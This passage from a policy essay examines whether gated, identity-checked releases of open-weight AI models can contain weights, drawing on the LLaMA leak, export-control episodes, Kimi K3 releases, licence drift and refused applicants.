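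NTIA recognised a timing problem with the plan. Restrictions work best before a capability appears in an open-weight model, because afterwards the capability may be impossible to remove. NTIA therefore wanted the government to monitor closed models for early warning. It called the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open one matching it the "policymaking runway". Waiting for evidence becomes less useful as that time gets shorter.

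No federal requirement to gate downloads followed. President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and the administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to release open weights. NTIA had also wanted criteria for deciding which models to test before their weights became public. The government set up a voluntary safety review in 2026, but MacCarthy reports that it apparently excludes open-weight models. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published the framework by mid-October and that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

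### Kimi K3 and the industry letter

Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models in July 2026, which suggested that their lead was short. A White House official accused its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of using banned Nvidia chips and of distilling American models, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over such "theft". Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) questioned the claim that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5, because the model had only been available for a short time.

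ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, lists measures officials had discussed, including limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings. In 2025, the Commerce Department had also considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations subject to trade restrictions. Americans would then have needed a government licence to use the laboratories' technology, so the government would, in effect, have controlled access to it.

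The industry's letter against restrictions, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on July 24 with 25 signatories. Willison counted 235 by August 2 in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in keeping open models unrestricted. For example, Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on.

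The letter does not mention gates or identity checks. It describes open-weight models as ones that "anyone can download", which would not be true of a model behind a selective gate. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but they do not specify what evidence would make a restriction timely. This is a serious difficulty for a gate, because by the time a published model has demonstrably caused harm, the people who want to misuse it may already have a copy.

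The campaign seems to have had some success. MacCarthy credits it in part with the exclusion of open weights from the government's safety review. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by October the government had not put Chinese open-weight companies on the Entity List over distillation, although Washington was pursuing narrower measures such as procurement bans.

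### Export controls as a route to identity checks

Export controls could make identity checks compulsory even if no law mentions gates. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, an essay written soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, explains that a developer barred from giving a model to people in certain countries has to find out who is downloading it. The essay concludes that this requirement would destroy "the core of open access", while foreign users could still get the weights through theft or a middleman. The requirement would also do little about misuse by Americans.

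Checking users' nationality can be hard even for a hosted model. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12, 2026 that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. The department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert.

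Anthropic could comply by closing a service it controlled. The developer of an open-weight model would have to check nationality before the first download or not publish the weights.

This argument is strong against controls on every open-weight model but weaker against a gate on a few dangerous ones. The essay itself proposes assessing each model under independent oversight and, much as Özcan and colleagues do, reserving the riskiest for vetted researchers, which would still require identity checks.

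## Do gates hold, and whom do they turn away?

Supporters of vetting expect a gate to keep the weights among approved people, at least for a while. Opponents expect the weights to leak anyway, so the gate would mainly burden honest applicants. The best-known evidence comes from the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights under a non-commercial licence, and Meta decided case by case. On March 3, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to delete. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, LLaMA became the most powerful language model available to the public. A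 Meta spokesperson admitted that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy.

On March 6, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the weights, and Hugging Face complied. On March 20, Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site for sharing code, about a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, most of them copies of the one containing the script (Meta, 2023). These requests worked on companies that respond to copyright notices, but not on BitTorrent users or people who had already saved the file.

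*Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the programmer Simon Willison quickly got the second-smallest version of the model running on a laptop. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, turned the same version into a chatbot, and users got it to produce hate speech. Ortega said the copy was a legitimate download. If so, this misuse did not depend on the leak, and a passport check would probably not have prevented it.

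Meanwhile, Stanford researchers who had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions withheld their weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. People who respected Meta's terms therefore had less access than people who ignored them. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

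On June 6, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered hosting the model instead (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). Their press release, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), said the vetting appeared "minimal". Zuckerberg declined to comment, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak*, which also quoted experts who saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI.

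Meta loosened its gate after the leak. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 for commercial use as well as research, and people outside research could apply for access. Meta argued that open release would encourage responsible innovation and help small businesses.

The leak of Meta's model weights is strong evidence that a light check on applicants cannot keep a model that many people want from spreading. It is weaker evidence about identity verification, because nobody has shown that Meta checked documents or that the person who leaked the weights would have failed a document check.

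The case also provides little evidence about how much harm the leak caused. The senators mentioned people using LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, but their concerns about spam and cybercrime were mostly predictions. Measuring the harm would require knowing what the same people would have done with other models. For the period after July, it would also require separating the effects of the leaked weights from those of Llama 2, which was easier to get.

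### Other limited releases

Stable Diffusion's weights had also leaked from a limited release, before LLaMA's did. *BloombergGPT* (2023), a paper on a financial language model that came out weeks after the LLaMA leak, warned that limiting access to selected researchers does not guarantee that a model won't leak. Its main concern was confidential training data, because people can sometimes extract passages of it from a model's weights. For a company that trains a model on such data, even one leak could expose information it had spent decades collecting.

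A more encouraging example comes from Sweden. The developers of GPT-SW3, a family of models for the Nordic languages, reviewed applications by hand and first gave the weights to applicants from the region's language-technology community who wanted them for research. According to *GPT-SW3* (2023), this stage lasted about six months and revealed no significant flaws or adverse effects, and the developers then released the weights openly. The group was small and specialised, and few outsiders had much reason to want the models early. Far more people would try to get around a gate on a leading general-purpose model.

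### Why the number of recipients matters

A large vetted group is hard to keep secure because the chance of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose that each recipient independently has the same probability, *p*, of leaking the weights. The chance that none of *N* recipients leaks is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The values of *p* in the table are illustrative and do not come from data.

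| Recipients | Chance of a leak if *p* is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a leak if *p* is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 10% | About 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | About 10% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

An identity check could lower *p*. People may be more careful with a file if the developer knows their real names, and some who intend to leak it may not apply. But if each recipient is a tenth as likely to leak the file, the developer can admit only about ten times as many people at the same overall risk. A developer willing to accept a 10% chance of a leak could admit about 105 people at the higher value of *p* and about 1,050 at the lower one. Meta's public gate on Llama was open to far more people than that.

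The deterrent also depends on whether the developer can trace a leak. If everyone receives an identical file, the developer can only narrow the suspects to the list of verified names. To identify the source, the developer would need to put a distinct hidden mark in each copy, and the mark would have to survive further training and conversion to other formats. Solaiman cited research that found that many existing methods for protecting models are vulnerable to attack, and noted that these methods verify who owns a model but not who is using it.

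Some leaks would happen however well the developer knew the recipients. A hacker can steal the weights from an honest university, and a researcher can leave them on an unsecured server. A passport check doesn't test anyone's computer security, so storage rules like those that genetic archives impose might lower *p* more than a better identity check would.

In practice, recipients are not independent or equally reliable. If fifty of them keep the weights on the same server, one break-in exposes all fifty copies, and a few careless recipients can account for most of the risk. The risk also grows the longer recipients keep the weights. If *p* is each recipient's chance of a leak per year, 100 recipients who keep the weights for ten years pose the same risk as 1,000 who keep them for one. A short staged release is therefore easier to protect than a permanent programme for researchers.

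The LLaMA case does not help to estimate *p*, because one leak from an unknown number of recipients is consistent with a wide range of values. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, and an answer would have supplied the missing number.

### Copies without the original gate

Many gated models can spread outside their gates without a leak. The Llama licence, for example, lets recipients pass on the weights, so anyone who has them can post a modified version, which has no gate unless the uploader turns one on.

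Such reposting is common, usually for practical reasons. Some groups specialise in converting models to formats that run on smaller machines or in particular programs. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed download records from Hugging Face, where several of them work, counting at most one download per user per day. Among models less than a year old, three of the converting groups accounted for over 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025. A converted version of the smallest Llama 3.2 model was among the ten most downloaded, but Meta's own gated version was not.

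Most people who chose the converted file probably did so because it would run on their computer, not to avoid Meta's form. Either way, Meta has no access request from anyone who got the model only from a converter's ungated page.

Longpre and colleagues also found that gated models made up about 3.6% of downloads from the site in 2025. For two-thirds of those downloads, users only had to accept conditions, and for the rest they also had to share information. The gated share would be higher if gates did not discourage downloads.

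Licence terms often disappear as models spread. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models into GitHub projects and found that in 35.5% of cases where a project used a model, it dropped restrictive clauses by applying a more permissive licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about two million models, found a similar drift from Llama, Gemma and OpenRAIL licences towards permissive ones, even where this might breach the original terms. A developer who wants every later copy to have a gate would be relying on people who often don't pass on the licence terms. But some do, and several medical models built on Llama still have custom licences that users must accept.

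### When a similar model is free

Meta's gate had more to protect in early 2023, when LLaMA was ahead of other public models, than it does now. Meta still gates older Llama models, but people can download comparable ungated models. The medical study *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) used 22 open-weight models in June 2026. The Qwen3 and Mistral models and some of the DeepSeek models were ungated, while several Llama and Gemma models required an access request. A researcher whom Meta turned away could have done similar work with Qwen3.

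The strongest open-weight models also appear to be available without vetting. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* called the licence restrictive, but a licence does not control who can download the weights. In November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of a stronger successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before the release, Andreas Maier wrote in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that anyone would be able to download them.

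A model may be a good substitute for another in ordinary work but a poor one for an attacker. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network. On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. If the developer of one of those American models had released its weights behind a gate at the time, the gate would have withheld attack skills that people could not get from K3.

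This kind of lead may not last long. On Moonshot's own test, in which a model must exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot announced the two models about three months apart.

Moonshot tried to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, which Maier says had grown as a side effect of training on broad coding data and security tasks. It removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these cuts, so the filtering roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed. Maier notes that 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download.

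Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company compared K3.1 Pro with closed models that had been public for at least three months and found that the model was behind them. This comparison tests marginal risk relative to hosted models, but it leaves out the control that a developer keeps over a hosted model after release.

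Filtering has a clear advantage over a gate because it affects every copy, including leaked and converted ones, and requires no personal data. But a gate could give trusted security teams a model with all its skills intact. Someone with enough computing power might also restore some of the skill lost to filtering through further training, although a model with nearly three trillion weights is expensive to train.

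Filtering, like a gate, does less to stop attackers when a rival developer does not do the same. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks, more than the filtered K3.1 Pro. An attacker who cares only about this score would choose DeepSeek's model.

Chinese models like these may become harder to get abroad. AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find software flaws. If the final rules covered open weights, Chinese developers might have to limit foreign downloads or remove more of these skills before release. Either change would make a gate on an American model more useful.

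### People whom the gates refuse

A gate burdens users even when it fails to contain the weights. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, found that getting permission was the most common topic among users of general language models. It came up in 69 of about 400 threads, and most threads about access concerned Llama. One user, who had given only a name and an affiliation, complained of being refused without a reason and suspected that either the name or the label "independent researcher" was the cause. Another had waited three days for Llama 4, although permission normally came within two hours.

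These threads can't be used to estimate a refusal rate, because people who get access quickly have little reason to post. Seven of the 21 general models in the study were based on Llama, which helps explain why access came up so often. But the complaints do show what applicants find difficult. Someone who doesn't know why they were refused can't tell whether they made a mistake on the form or failed a legal check.

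Applicants for Meta's image model SAM 3.1 have had similar trouble. In *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, an independent developer in China wrote that Meta had refused access without giving a reason. The developer then published a project page and offered further proof of identity, but could not submit a corrected form because the first request had been rejected. *Request for reconsideration of gated model access* is from an academic at a Chinese university who wanted the model for non-commercial research on robots and was also refused.

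The academic's university has been on the US Entity List since 2020, so Meta may have been following trade rules. That would not explain the developer's case, since no such employer appears in the request. Two cases are too few to show that Meta treats Chinese applicants differently. Meta could settle the question by publishing refusal rates by country, since it collects each applicant's country and knows the outcome of each request.

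Decisions can also be inconsistent. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user had permission through Meta's website but not through Hugging Face. Another member explained that Meta's staff had evidently decided differently on the second request. If both decisions concerned the same person and model, the refusal had no security benefit, because the user could download the weights from Meta.

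An identity check could help some of these applicants. An independent researcher with no well-known employer could at least prove they were real. But the check wouldn't help someone refused because of their nationality, and it would add an obstacle for people without an accepted document. Clear reasons for refusals and a chance to appeal would help more people, though Meta would need staff to handle the appeals, and dishonest applicants could learn from detailed reasons what to write.

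### The export order of June 2026

A nationality check can affect people whom the government did not mean to exclude. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models for everyone, including American customers. Khawam notes that the order covered foreign people inside the United States as well as abroad. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough.

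A developer with a gated download could spend days checking each applicant before releasing the file, because no existing customers would be waiting for a service to come back. But confirming who someone is may not settle whether the developer can lawfully give them the weights, since an ordinary driving licence, unlike a passport, usually doesn't show nationality.

Mistakes would be harder to correct than in Anthropic's case, because the developer could not recall downloaded copies. If such an order arrived after people had downloaded a model, the developer could stop new downloads but could not check the nationality of everyone who received a copy from someone else.
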